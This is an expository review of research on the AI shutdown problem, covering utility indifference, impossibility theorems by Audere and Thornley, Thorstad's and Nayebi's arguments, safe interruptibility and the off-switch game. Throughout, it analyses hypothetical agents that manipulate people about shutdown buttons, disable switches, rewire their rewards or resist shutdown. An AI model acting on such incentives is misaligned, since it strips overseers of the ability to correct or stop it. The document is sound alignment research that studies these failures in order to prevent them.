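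Taylor counted the betting as one of two reasons why the causal version fails. When she raised the same objection under *a shutdown problem proposal*, a defender of the later design replied that it need not rule the design out, since corrigible agents will probably be inefficient in some ways. The reply seems right if the losses are small and the designers can foresee them. It is less reassuring if the agent controls a lot of resources and deals with others who know its weakness. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that some oddity of this sort is unavoidable, because an agent can't robustly combine indifference to an event with sane betting.

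### Stopping people from using other means

Taylor's other objection is that people who push the button and see nothing happen might turn to bombs. This would rarely happen, because the button rarely fails. But the agent cares about U_N only in worlds where the mechanism holds the button up, and in those worlds every push fails.

Suppose the agent's work is worth 10, the chance of a push is still 20 per cent, and bombs stop the agent half the time when the button fails. In the worlds with the button held up, the work is then worth 10 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5), or 9. If the agent loses half a point by manipulating people so that they never resort to bombs, the work is worth 9.5, so it manipulates them. The method that loses the least value may well be to keep them from wanting to press the button, since people who never push it never find out that it has failed. The agent therefore has a motive to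 manipulate the people who press the button, even though it is indifferent to the button's state.

Designers could promise not to use bombs if the button fails. Taylor found this brittle and unrealistic. It would also be strange to give up another way of stopping the agent when the button doesn't work, since that is when people most need one. Taylor thought both problems arise because the agent ignores nearly all the worlds that might be real and, in the remaining ones, has odd beliefs about how the button relates to human intentions. She would have preferred a form of indifference without causal counterfactuals but was unsure whether one exists.

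### The same bets with Armstrong's random gate

Armstrong's gate almost always lets the shutdown signal through, but the agent plans as if the gate will block it. This solves the problem in the coin and arm examples. If the coin lands tails, the agent receives what it would have received on tails with the signal blocked, which is 0, so it gains nothing by pressing the button after bad luck. This works only if the agent can't influence the gate. If it could make the gate block the signal exactly when its lottery ticket won, it would again have an outcome pump.

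It is easy to construct one of the bad gambles that Soares and colleagues warned of. Suppose the gate blocks one signal in a million, and the agent owns assets worth 10 under U_N. It finds a partner with assets worth 100 and proposes a bet that takes effect only if someone presses the button. If the signal gets through, the partner takes everything the agent has. If the gate blocks it, the agent takes everything the partner has.

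The partner expects to win the bet 999,999 times in a million. But the rule makes the agent indifferent to the gate, so it gives a world where the signal gets through as much weight as one where the gate blocks it. It therefore values the bet at 110 after a press, while without a press it has only its original 10. So it takes the bet and arranges for someone to press the button, and almost certainly loses everything.

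The gate also gives the agent a reason to stop people from using bombs. The gate's baseline is a world where the signal fails, and people who notice the failure may turn to bombs instead. If bombs would halve the value of the agent's work, a press leaves the agent with 5 points instead of 10, even after compensation, so the agent has an ordinary motive to prevent the press.

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that an agent whose reward is constant whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds. They call this effective disbelief and present it as a tool for designers who want an agent to disregard some event.

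### What the wristband robot does under each counterfactual

Armstrong and O'Rourke also worked out two counterfactual methods for the robot that gives out wristbands at a concert and later sells drinks. Half of the visitors are adults, and two-thirds of visitors look like they belong to their actual age group. A human checks 1 per cent of visitors after the robot's decision, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 point from the robot for it. The robot also loses 1 point whenever it asks for identification. It gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

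If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, it can expect 149/300 of a point per visitor, or about 0.50. If it gives everyone a wristband, it can expect 0.99.

Both methods replace the wristband with an *unriggable* event, meaning one whose probability doesn't depend on what the agent does. In the policy counterfactual, the event is whether the visitor would have a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. Only adults would, so the event depends on the visitor's age and not on whom the robot actually gives wristbands to. Serving a visitor who looks adult is now worth 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/3 of a point, and serving one who looks young is worth −1/3, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. The default policy doesn't have to be a good one, because the robot only has to imagine following it. Always checking identification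 would earn the robot −1 per visitor.

The method requires a suitable default policy, and Armstrong and O'Rourke add that it does not help when people want actual control of the agent. For a shutdown button, the agent's behavior would depend on the event "people would have pressed the button if the agent had followed its default policy". The agent would obey button presses in that hypothetical history and could ignore actual ones.

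The causal counterfactual restores some real control. The robot now earns 1 point for a drink only if the visitor is an adult *and* a human has checked, and loses 1 only if the visitor is a minor and a human has checked. For a visitor who looks young, the sums per visitor are:

| Robot's choice | Expected fine | Expected reward from drinks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | 2/300 | 1/300 | −1/300 |
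| Don't give one | 1/300 | 1/300 | 0 |

The reward from drinks is the same in both rows because a human check gives the visitor the right wristband whatever the robot did, so the robot gains nothing from extra wristbands. At the bar, the robot usually can't tell whether a human has checked a visitor, so it treats the wristband as if a human had, and serves anyone wearing one.

The human check plays the same role as Taylor's die. It is a rare event outside the robot's control that fixes what the robot might otherwise manipulate, and the robot earns its bar rewards only when the check happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke require that the agent can never rule out every such event, because an agent that did so would have nothing left to work for. They also assume that the agent knows the true probabilities. Suitable events are easy to find at a concert, where somebody already carries out random checks.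 For a shutdown button, designers would have to build the mechanism and keep a very capable agent from discovering how the die had landed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke admit to a further weakness in their corrective reward, which compensates the agent for a change of goals. An agent that deleted it from its own code would neither gain nor lose expected reward, so it has no incentive to keep the corrective reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the whole value of the new goal, for instance 99.99 per cent of it. The agent would then also care a little about its stop function. On the construction site, it would lose 0.1 points if the button were pressed and the machinery could not be stopped, ten times what it gives up by having the stop function. But its expected reward would again depend slightly on whether the button is pressed, which gives it a small motive to interfere. Armstrong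 and O'Rourke describe indifference as less than corrigibility.

### Does this solve the narrow problem of switching goals?

The forum post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces MIRI's recent account of this work. MIRI recalls holding workshops with various mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, at which nobody came up with a really good idea. According to MIRI, one clever idea amounts to an AI that believes no one can ever press its shutdown button. Such an AI would terrify its user after every setback so that the user would press the button. Since the AI believes presses are impossible, it would then believe that setbacks are impossible too.

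One commenter disagreed because utility indifference, with a known tweak against managing the news, seemed to them to solve the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals at any moment without giving it a reason to control the switch. In their example, Bob and Alice are walking around London. Bob earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he reaches Tower Bridge. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When the button is pressed, a device calculates how long Bob would need to reach each place from where he is, and adjusts his pay so that he expects the same amount as before. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

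The comment is right about terrifying the user. If Bob runs into a traffic jam, the device accounts for the jam, so he gains nothing by provoking Alice into pressing the button. MIRI's description fits an agent that averages over the cases without a press, as in the 2015 formula, but not one that calculates its compensation from the situation at the moment of the press. A reply under *a shutdown problem proposal* makes the same distinction in defence of the later design.

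Taylor's bets are harder to deal with, because the device can preserve Bob's indifference to the button or his judgement about bets, but not both. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that Alice will press the button, and a stranger offers Bob a bet that pays him £1 if she doesn't and costs him £100 if she does. If the device adjusts Bob's pay to cover his losses from the bet, he counts it as a certain gain of £1 and accepts, although it loses £29.30 on average. If the device ignores bets, Bob refuses this one but accepts a fairer one, such as winning £1 if she doesn't press and losing £1 if she does. He is then £2 worse off if she presses, so he has a reason to keep Alice away from the button.

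Whether Bob would also interfere with Alice's other means of stopping him depends on a detail that the example leaves out. Suppose that if the signal failed and Bob kept walking to the bridge, Alice would chase him in a taxi and delay him by 15 minutes. If the device calculates what he would have earned *after a failed signal*, it must include the delay. A press then costs him £15, so he has a reason to let down the taxi's tyres. If it calculates what he would have earned *had Alice never wanted to redirect him*, there is no chase, so he has no reason to interfere. The example gives the second result without having to define that history, because its formula contains only travel times. Designers of a real agent would have to specify a history in which people never wanted to press the button, and Armstrong introduced his random event to avoid having to define something like that.

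The commenter also pointed out that Bob won't spend even one second on a route that passes near both places in case his destination changes. He has no reason to change the batteries in his radio receiver either. If the problem is defined narrowly as switching between two goals, the proposal achieves most of what the comment claims, provided that nobody offers Bob a bet and Alice has no taxi. But the agent is still indifferent to whether the switch works.

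## How far the negative results generalize

The theorems of Soares and colleagues refute two formulas, one with a fixed payoff for shutting down and one with the correction term f. They leave open whether some other utility function could solve the shutdown problem. Their strongest further claim was that it "seems possible" that no simple combination of U_N and U_S in the second form can meet all five requirements. Soares and colleagues added that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization, but they did not know what could replace it.

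The negative results don't extend to every utility function in the three-step model. For any behaviour, meaning a first action together with a second action for each thing the agent might observe, there is a utility function that assigns 1 if the agent behaves in exactly that way and 0 if it doesn't. An agent maximizing this function will follow the chosen behaviour, even if that includes obeying the button, leaving the programmers alone and building only machines that stop. So if there is any behaviour the designers would be happy with, some utility function produces it. But they can't write this function without knowing in advance what the agent should do in every situation, and they lack a general method for turning any U_N and U_S into a suitable function without that knowledge.

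### Max Tegmark's question

The physicist Max Tegmark asked Fallenstein whether any utility function U could make an agent maximize U_N until someone presses the button and U_S afterwards, without the bad consequences of the 2015 formula. He allowed U to combine the two functions in a more complicated way than adding a term. Fallenstein replied that the answer is either trivial or underspecified, depending on what the requirement on U means.

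The right second action is fairly clear, because by then the agent has seen whether anyone pressed the button. The first action is harder, because the agent must choose it before it knows. One way to make the demand on the first action precise is to require that it maximize E[U_N | no press; a₁], which the correction term achieves. This requirement determines the agent's behavior in every situation, apart from ties. Any other utility function that meets it will make its maximizer do the same things, including managing the news. So the answer to Tegmark's question is yes, and the proof is almost immediate.

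Alternatively, designers can interpret the demand differently. Armstrong's random gate and Olah and Taylor's causal counterfactuals both amount to such interpretations, and each has its own faults. Fallenstein pointed out that no theorem can settle which interpretations are reasonable.

Fallenstein's answer seems right to me only in that it replaces one task with another. A useful impossibility theorem has to start from conditions that any acceptable reading would satisfy, and then show that they conflict.

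### Northland and Southland

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, which the user Audere posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2023, attempts this with two conditions. Both concern an event, such as a button press, and a utility function U that describes the agent's work.

- Weak indifference: if action A has a higher expected U than action B when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers A.
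- Sane pure bets: if A and B make the event equally likely, and A has the higher expected U overall, the agent prefers A.

Weak indifference formalizes the second and third requirements. If action A is better than action B whether or not the button is pressed, B can come out ahead overall only by making the more valuable case likelier. An agent that chose B for this reason would be accepting a worse result in both cases to influence the button. Sane pure bets formalizes part of the fifth requirement. When the agent's choice between two actions doesn't affect the odds of a press, it should do its job well.

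The proof uses a war between Northland and Southland, which exactly one of them will win. The agent should make money without caring who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. A winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays nothing. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting. He also urges the local king to surrender, which leaves that country with only a 10 per cent chance of winning.

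| Courier goes to | Bet on | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The two conditions require four preferences:

1. With the courier in Northland, a bet on Southland is worth 0.8 and a bet on Northland 0.1. The odds of the war are the same, so by sane pure bets the agent prefers to bet on Southland.
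2. It could place the same bet on Southland by sending the courier to Southland. This saves the fee, so it is better by 0.1 whoever wins. By weak indifference, the agent prefers it.
3. With the courier in Southland, a bet on Northland is worth 0.8 and a bet on Southland 0.1. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers to bet on Northland.
4. It could place that bet by sending the courier to Northland, which is again better by 0.1 whoever wins. By weak indifference, the agent prefers this.

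The agent is now back at the first row of the table, which it rejected in step 1. It prefers each option to the one before it, so its preferences form a cycle, like those of the traveller who keeps paying to move between Memphis, New York and Chicago.

An ordinary U-maximizer avoids the circle by violating weak indifference. It pays the fee of 0.1 because the courier then weakens the country the agent has bet against. The agent with the correction term avoids the circle by betting badly. If "Northland wins" stands for "nobody presses the button", this agent looks only at the column for a Northland victory, where its best score is 1.0. It therefore bets on Northland and sends the courier there, for an expected score of only 0.1 when 0.8 was available.

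The numbers don't depend on anything special about wars. If U gives different scores to at least two outcomes, we can rescale it so that the worse one scores −0.1 and the better one scores 1. Every score in the table is then the value of some lottery between these two outcomes, so we can construct the same circle for any such U.

Audere illustrates the resulting losses with an agent whose U_N counts the paperclips that exist a year from now. Someone offers the agent a bet in a sealed container that nobody will open for 364 days, long after the shutdown decision. The bet creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if someone does. The agent with the correction term accepts the bet even if a press is nearly certain, and even though the bet can't affect whether the button is pressed.

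The proof rules out only agents that satisfy both conditions in every possible decision problem, so the shutdown problem may still be solvable. An agent might violate one condition in limited ways that do little harm. Audere recommends looking for such agents instead of testing one formula after another and being surprised by each failure.

It is also doubtful that a corrigible agent should always satisfy sane pure bets. A comment under the proof describes an AI that has to raise human intelligence with nanomedicine. It can run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that makes people cleverer but also makes them love the AI and never want to shut it down. Either way, the chance of a press is close to zero. The virus works sooner, so it scores higher on U_N, and sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer it. The condition compares the chances of a press, regardless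 of how the agent made them low. Giving up the condition therefore isn't purely a loss, though this doesn't justify the bet that destroys a million paperclips.

### Agents without a utility function

Audere's proof still uses a utility function to evaluate the agent. Thornley proved three theorems about agents that have preferences but need not have a utility function. These preferences are over lotteries, which assign probabilities to complete courses of events, including the agent's own actions.

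In the First Theorem, the agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Say the chance of a press is 50 per cent if it leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. The choice affects nothing else, and after a press the agent shuts down immediately. The theorem has six premises:

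- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would do or get at the next step, and uses the prediction to evaluate what it can do now.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: if two courses of events differ only in whether the agent tried to influence the button, it is indifferent between them.
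- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between things the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

An agent that meets these premises will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects with one.

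Suppose the agent prefers to stay on. The futures in which it stays on differ only in what it did about the button, and it doesn't care about that, so it considers them equally good. The same is true of the futures in which it shuts down. Its three options therefore differ only in how likely it is to stay on. The chance is 50 per cent if it leaves the button alone, 90 per cent if it tries to prevent a press and 10 per cent if it tries to provoke one. By Better Chances, it tries to prevent the press.

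The agent would have no reason to touch the button if it had no preference between the two futures. The Second Theorem limits how often the agent can lack a preference. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then anything it considers better than X it also considers better than Y, and anything it considers worse than X it also considers worse than Y.

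Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. It can find zero to five facts in either a short life, which ends with an early shutdown, or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with three. Then it must prefer a long life with four facts to that short life, and that short life to a long life with two. The agent can therefore be indifferent between any given short life and at most one long life, so it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to prevent or cause a press.

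This problem gets worse the more finely an agent distinguishes outcomes. With a hundred levels of success instead of six, the agent can lack a preference in at most 100 of 10,000 pairs. An agent that hardly distinguished good work from bad would do better, but it would not be very useful.

The result does not apply to an agent with the correction term, because such an agent violates Option Set Independence. It values shutdown at 10 if it could otherwise have done work worth 10, and at 20 if the work was worth 20. So whether it prefers shutdown to another outcome worth 15 depends on what else it could have done. Thornley thinks this approach shows some promise but cites the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

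### What patience adds

The Third Theorem concerns the hope that interfering with the button would usually take too much time and energy to be worthwhile. It assumes Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity, and that all that matters about a course of events is how much utility the agent gets at each step and when someone presses the button.

Suppose the agent gets i at one step and j at a later one, with everything else held fixed. It is patient about this pair if it would give up e at the earlier step to gain k × e at the later one, but would not give up l × e at the later step to gain e at the earlier one. In symbols, it prefers (i − e, j + ke) to (i, j), and (i, j) to (i + e, j − le). We can compare (i, j) with (i, shutdown), where pressing the shutdown button ends the run before the agent collects j.

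- If the agent finds (i, j) at least as good as (i, shutdown), it must prefer (i − e, j + ke) to (i, shutdown). It would accept a loss of e at the earlier step as part of a course on which it keeps running.
- Otherwise it prefers (i, shutdown) to (i, j), and so also to (i + e, j − le). It would forgo e at the earlier step as part of a course on which it shuts down.

By Completeness, one of these must be true. The fact-finder shows how large the sacrifice can be. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which requires little patience. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether it runs for one more step before a shutdown if it finds nothing in that step. Then it prefers finding nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to finding 50 facts at the first and being shut down at the second. It would give up 50 facts to keep running. A perfectly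 patient agent, which doesn't care when it finds its facts, would give up 100.

The agent gives up 50 facts to get 101 in return, not for survival as such, so its choice is less surprising than it may sound. The theorem shows that designers can't rely on the size of the sacrifice to protect the button, since a more patient agent will give up more. It doesn't establish how much an agent will have to give up to interfere. Thornley finds impatient agents a promising idea, but an agent becomes less useful as it becomes more impatient, and one with no patience would consider only its next step.

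Thornley examines the other premises in the same way, asking whether a useful agent could violate them and whether this would help keep it under control. He finds none for which both answers are clearly yes. An agent that violated Backward Induction couldn't think even one step ahead, and Better Chances seems to be a minimum requirement for acting sensibly under uncertainty. His own later design gives up Completeness, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a similar choice, judging by its title.

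Designers who write down one fixed utility function can't drop most of these premises. An agent that maximizes it automatically has complete and transitive preferences that don't depend on what other options are available, and it always prefers a better chance of outcomes it ranks higher. They can most easily drop the premise about button manipulation.

### Making the agent dislike manipulation

Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation allows the agent to care a great deal about whether someone presses the button. It only requires the agent to be indifferent to whether it tries to influence this. An alternative might be to build an agent that dislikes trying.

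Thornley's answer is about trained agents. Suppose trainers reward an agent less whenever it blocks a person's way to the shutdown button, until it always lets the person through. It may have learned to leave the button alone, or only to stay out of the way. It could still hide behaviour that people would object to, talk them out of pressing the button with misleading arguments, make threats, recruit other agents or build a decoy button. Even if the trainers trained against each of these methods, they would not know whether the agent had acquired a general aversion to manipulating the button or a collection of narrow ones. The collection is a real possibility because there seems to be no simple formula for what counts as manipulating a button.

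The aversion might also be too weak. Suppose staying on is worth 10 points to an agent and shutting down is worth 5, and the agent can cut the chance that the shutdown button is pressed from 50 to 10 per cent. Doing so gains it an expected 0.4 × 5, or 2 points, so an aversion worth 3 points is enough to deter it. If the agent then discovers an opportunity that makes staying on worth 100 points, the expected gain rises to 0.4 × 95, or 38 points, and the same aversion is no longer enough.

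Only half of this applies to explicitly specified agents. Their designers don't have to guess how strong an aversion is, because they wrote it. If U_N has a known maximum and minimum, they can make the penalty for manipulation larger than the difference between the two. But they still have to define manipulation, so they face the 2015 paper's objection that the agent will search for whatever the definition leaves out. Thornley's defence also concerns how confident we could be in an aversion, and doesn't show that a good one is impossible. He concludes that such an aversion can be at most part of a solution.

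### A request as evidence

Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the First Theorem but doubts that it describes the situation people worry about. He gives the example of his dog picking up something disgusting on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it, but when told to drop it, he prefers to drop it and does. Thorstad argues that the First Theorem covers only the kind of preference the dog has before he is told, because in Thornley's setting nobody has yet asked the agent to shut down.

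He therefore adds an earlier step, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. The request can change its decision in two ways:

- It is evidence. People who urgently ask an agent to stop probably have a reason, so the agent should think it likelier that carrying on will end in catastrophe. It may then want to be shut down, even if it doesn't care about button manipulation as such.
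- It becomes part of the history. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes won't be indifferent between complying with a request and resisting it, and so it violates Thornley's premise.

Thorstad argues that the theorem alone doesn't show that it is hard to design agents we could shut down before a catastrophe. He says that conclusion also requires assuming that the agents would be badly confused about morality and human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them. Thornley argues only that it is hard to build agents that *always* do what we want. Thorstad replies that an agent can sometimes fail to do what we want without being dangerous, as his dog does.

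This has force as an objection to arguments for existential risk, which is how Thorstad intends it. An AI system trained on a great deal of human behaviour might well have some regard for what people want, and anyone who thinks otherwise should say why. It is less clear how much the two effects help before anyone has made a request. In Thorstad's model, the request comes first, so the agent has no opportunity to prevent it. Yet the problem as he states it requires that the agent not try to prevent requests. An agent that merely dislikes disobeying can make sure that nobody gives the order. The 2015 agent with a low fixed payoff tries to stop anyone from pressing the button because it would obey if they did.

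The argument from evidence is stronger here, because an agent has a reason to keep receiving requests if it learns something useful from them. Whether it does depends on its goal. Suppose a broom has a 5 per cent chance of flooding the house, and its owner asks it to stop if and only if a flood is coming. The broom scores 10 for filling the cauldron and 0 for halting.

If U_N also assigns −100 to a flood, a broom that can't hear its owner has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. A broom that listens and obeys has an expected utility of 9.5, so the broom would give up as much as 5 points to keep its owner within earshot.

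If U_N counts only full cauldrons, pouring is worth 10 whether or not it causes a flood. The broom may understand why its owner is shouting, but nothing it learns lowers the score for pouring. If the owner has a switch that cuts the power, the broom expects a score of 9.5 if the switch works and 10 if it doesn't, so it would give up to half a point to disable the switch.

Thorstad's reply therefore helps a fixed, explicit U_N only if U_N already scores the thing people are worried about. The shutdown button is there for cases where the designers left something out. Designers could add a term for respecting requests, but that term would be as hard to define and weigh as a penalty for manipulation. The reply helps most with agents that are unsure what people want and treat a request as evidence about it, which is the approach Thorstad cites.

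### A no-go proposition for reward functions

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, states a broader negative result. His agent moves between states that it can't fully observe and collects a reward at each step. It maximizes the expected sum of its rewards, with each later step counting for less by a factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. The environment has three special features:

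- An action called OFF takes the agent to a state in which it receives a reward of 0 forever.
- An action called REWIRE permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant, r̄, which is more than twice the largest genuine reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people, but the reward function gives them positive rewards.

Nayebi's proposition is that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements across every environment of this kind. In his proof, he compares the agent's expected return from each option. Suppose γ is 0.9, the largest genuine reward is 1, and r̄ is 3. OFF is worth 0, so the agent won't choose it if any other option has positive value. Honest work is worth at most 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10, while REWIRE is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9), or 30, so the agent rewires its rewards whenever it can. Nayebi then adds a state with a reward of r̄/2, here 1.5, that the agent can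 reach only through a catastrophe, and argues that the agent will go there. He concludes that the agent violates the second and fifth requirements, and notes that the argument also works in environments where rewards depend on the whole history.

The proposition is weaker than it looks, because OFF is an action the agent takes itself and the model contains no button or request. An agent can stay on without violating any of the five requirements if nobody has asked it to shut down. Designers could also make the reward depend on a request, and make it negative if the agent carries on afterwards, so that OFF became the better choice. But REWIRE defeats this, because it would replace the negative rewards too. Once the agent has rewired itself, it would lose up to 30 points by being shut down, so it has a strong reason to resist.

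The step about catastrophe is also flawed. If the new state's reward of 1.5 counts as genuine, r̄ is no longer more than twice the largest genuine reward, so the new environment breaks one of the premises. And an agent that can still rewire its rewards would take the 30 points from rewiring instead of the 15 available beyond the catastrophe.

Only an agent that maximizes the reward signal it will receive has a reason to choose REWIRE. A broom that maximizes U_N judges every action by its present utility function, including an action that would alter its rewards. A register that reads 3 forever doesn't fill any cauldrons, so the broom has no reason to choose REWIRE. Nayebi's result is a reasonable warning about agents that pursue a reward signal they can tamper with, but it doesn't extend the 2015 results to every utility function designers might write down. *Corrigibility Transformation*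 (2025) describes a construction for arbitrary goals that is meant to satisfy every requirement except the fourth, which it addresses with an extension.

Maximizing a single number can't be the source of the problem either. Nayebi's own design gives the agent five scores, with obedience weighted most heavily and the task least, but the agent maximizes their weighted sum, which is a single number. If the design works, it is because of what the five scores measure and because the one-step game in which he first proves it corrigible has no REWIRE action.

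## Learners that ignore interruption and agents unsure of their goal

In 2016, two groups described agents that let people stop them. One group showed that some learning algorithms don't learn to avoid interruption. The other showed that an agent has a reason to keep its off switch if it is unsure what people want and treats their use of the switch as evidence. Thorstad's reply to Thornley relies on the same idea. Neither result covers an agent that has a fixed utility function, foresees its own shutdown and takes it into account when planning.

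### What a learner picks up from being interrupted

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Their first example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward for that trip. The average reward for going outside is therefore only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers think the boxes outside are more important.

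Orseau and Armstrong wanted the learner to treat such interventions as not part of its task. In their set-up, pressing the button can replace the agent's chosen action with one from a separate interruption policy, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. A press at step t takes effect with probability θₜ, which the designers raise towards 1 over time. If every press worked from the start, the agent might never explore some situations enough to learn what to do in them.

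A learner is safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as would be best if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. More exactly, the definition concerns the gap, in each situation the interrupted agent reaches, between the reward it would expect without further interruptions and the most that any policy could expect without them. For any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy, there must be some schedule that brings θₜ to 1 under which this gap shrinks to zero. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrinks to zero.

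One of the paper's proofs uses an example of unwanted behavior, in which an agent avoids a room where it could be interrupted. In the first room, where nobody interrupts it, the agent can earn 0.9 at each step. It can also earn 1 by moving to a second room, where it earns 1 at each further step unless somebody interrupts it by forcing it to take an action that earns 0. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Without interruptions, earning 1 at every step is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2, while staying in the first room is worth 1.8. But if at least half the interruptions in the second room succeed, moving there is worth no more than 1.75. An agent that maximizes the reward it will actually collect therefore stays in the first room.

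### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms. Both keep a table with an estimated value, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. After the agent takes an action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state, the algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way towards a new figure:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × (the value of the best action in the new state).
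- Sarsa uses r + γ × (the value of the action the agent actually takes in the new state).

In the example with two rooms, the discount factor, γ, is 1/2, and the best action in the second room has a value of 2. The forced action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 2 one step later, so its value is 1/2 × 2 = 1. Q-learning values the move to the second room at 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 2, whether or not anybody interrupts. It learns that the forced action has a low value, but this doesn't reduce the value it gives to entering the room. Sarsa also computes 2 when nobody interrupts, but after an interruption it computes 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5. If people interrupt half the visits, its estimate settles at no more than 1.75, and it learns to stay in the first room.

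Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa with a small change. After an interruption, the altered algorithm updates its table using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. They proved that Q-learning and the altered Sarsa are safely interruptible in environments with finitely many states, provided the agent can get from any state to any other and never entirely stops exploring.

They also wanted a result for a learner with no practical limits. They rejected the best-known candidate, AIXI, an idealized agent that plans over every computable environment, because it may explore too little to find the best behaviour. Arbital still counts AIXI as interruptible, because AIXI plans on the assumption that it will always take the best action later. They instead used an agent designed by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, which goes through a list of all computable deterministic worlds,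 acts optimally for the first one that fits its experience, and occasionally explores at random for a while. After two small modifications, this agent is safely interruptible in the weaker sense if θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, about 7 per cent of interruptions would still fail at the millionth step, though a person who keeps trying to interrupt gets a new chance at every step.

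### Why this does not carry over to an agent that plans

Orseau and Armstrong presented their ideal learner as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. That claim seems too strong. The learner doesn't resist, because it plans as if it will choose all its own future actions and cannot represent somebody overriding them. Arbital calls this a kind of blindness that a generally intelligent AI would probably not share. The broom that jammed its switch acted on a prediction, not on experience of being switched off, so a guarantee about what agents learn from past interruptions would not have stopped it.

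The paper also assumes that the agent can't modify itself and that the designers have given it a correct reward function, neither of which the shutdown problem allows.

Like an agent under Armstrong's indifference rule, a safely interruptible learner has no reason to keep the button working. Orseau and Armstrong pointed out a related gap. People might want to interrupt a robot every night at 2 a.m. and have it prepare its work for the break, which an agent that ignores interruptions can't do. They wrote that this case "may require a completely different solution".

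Some press reports went much further than the paper. Newsweek wrote that the paper's methods "could one day save the world", and the World Economic Forum's website ran an article about it titled *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* (Myers, 2016). MIRI described interruptibility as an attempt to formalize the part of corrigibility that concerns people overriding an agent's actions, not changing its goals. The Future of Humanity Institute suggested practical uses, such as training a Mars rover on Earth. Technicians switch the rover off and carry it back whenever it strays out of bounds, but it shouldn't learn to rely on this because nobody will do it on Mars.

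### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the agent knows its goal. Their robot tries to maximize value for a human but doesn't know exactly what she values. It is considering an action worth U to her, and it has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass her, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
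- It can propose the action and wait. She then either switches it off, for 0, or lets it go ahead, for U.

The human can't write down her utility function, but she knows whether this action would be good for her, and she stops the robot exactly when U is negative.

Let G be the probability that the action is good, multiplied by its average value when it is good. Let L be the probability that it is bad, multiplied by its average cost when it is bad. Acting at once is worth G − L. Deferring is worth G, because the human prevents all the bad cases. Deferring therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G, so the gain over the better of the two is

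Δ = min(G, L).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Then G is 6 and L is 8. Acting is worth −2, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth 6. The next table shows what happens as the robot becomes more certain that the action is good.

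| Probability that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The robot needs no separate reward for shutting down, so its designers don't have to balance U_N against U_S. It accepts being switched off because it infers from the button press that the action would have been bad by its own standard.

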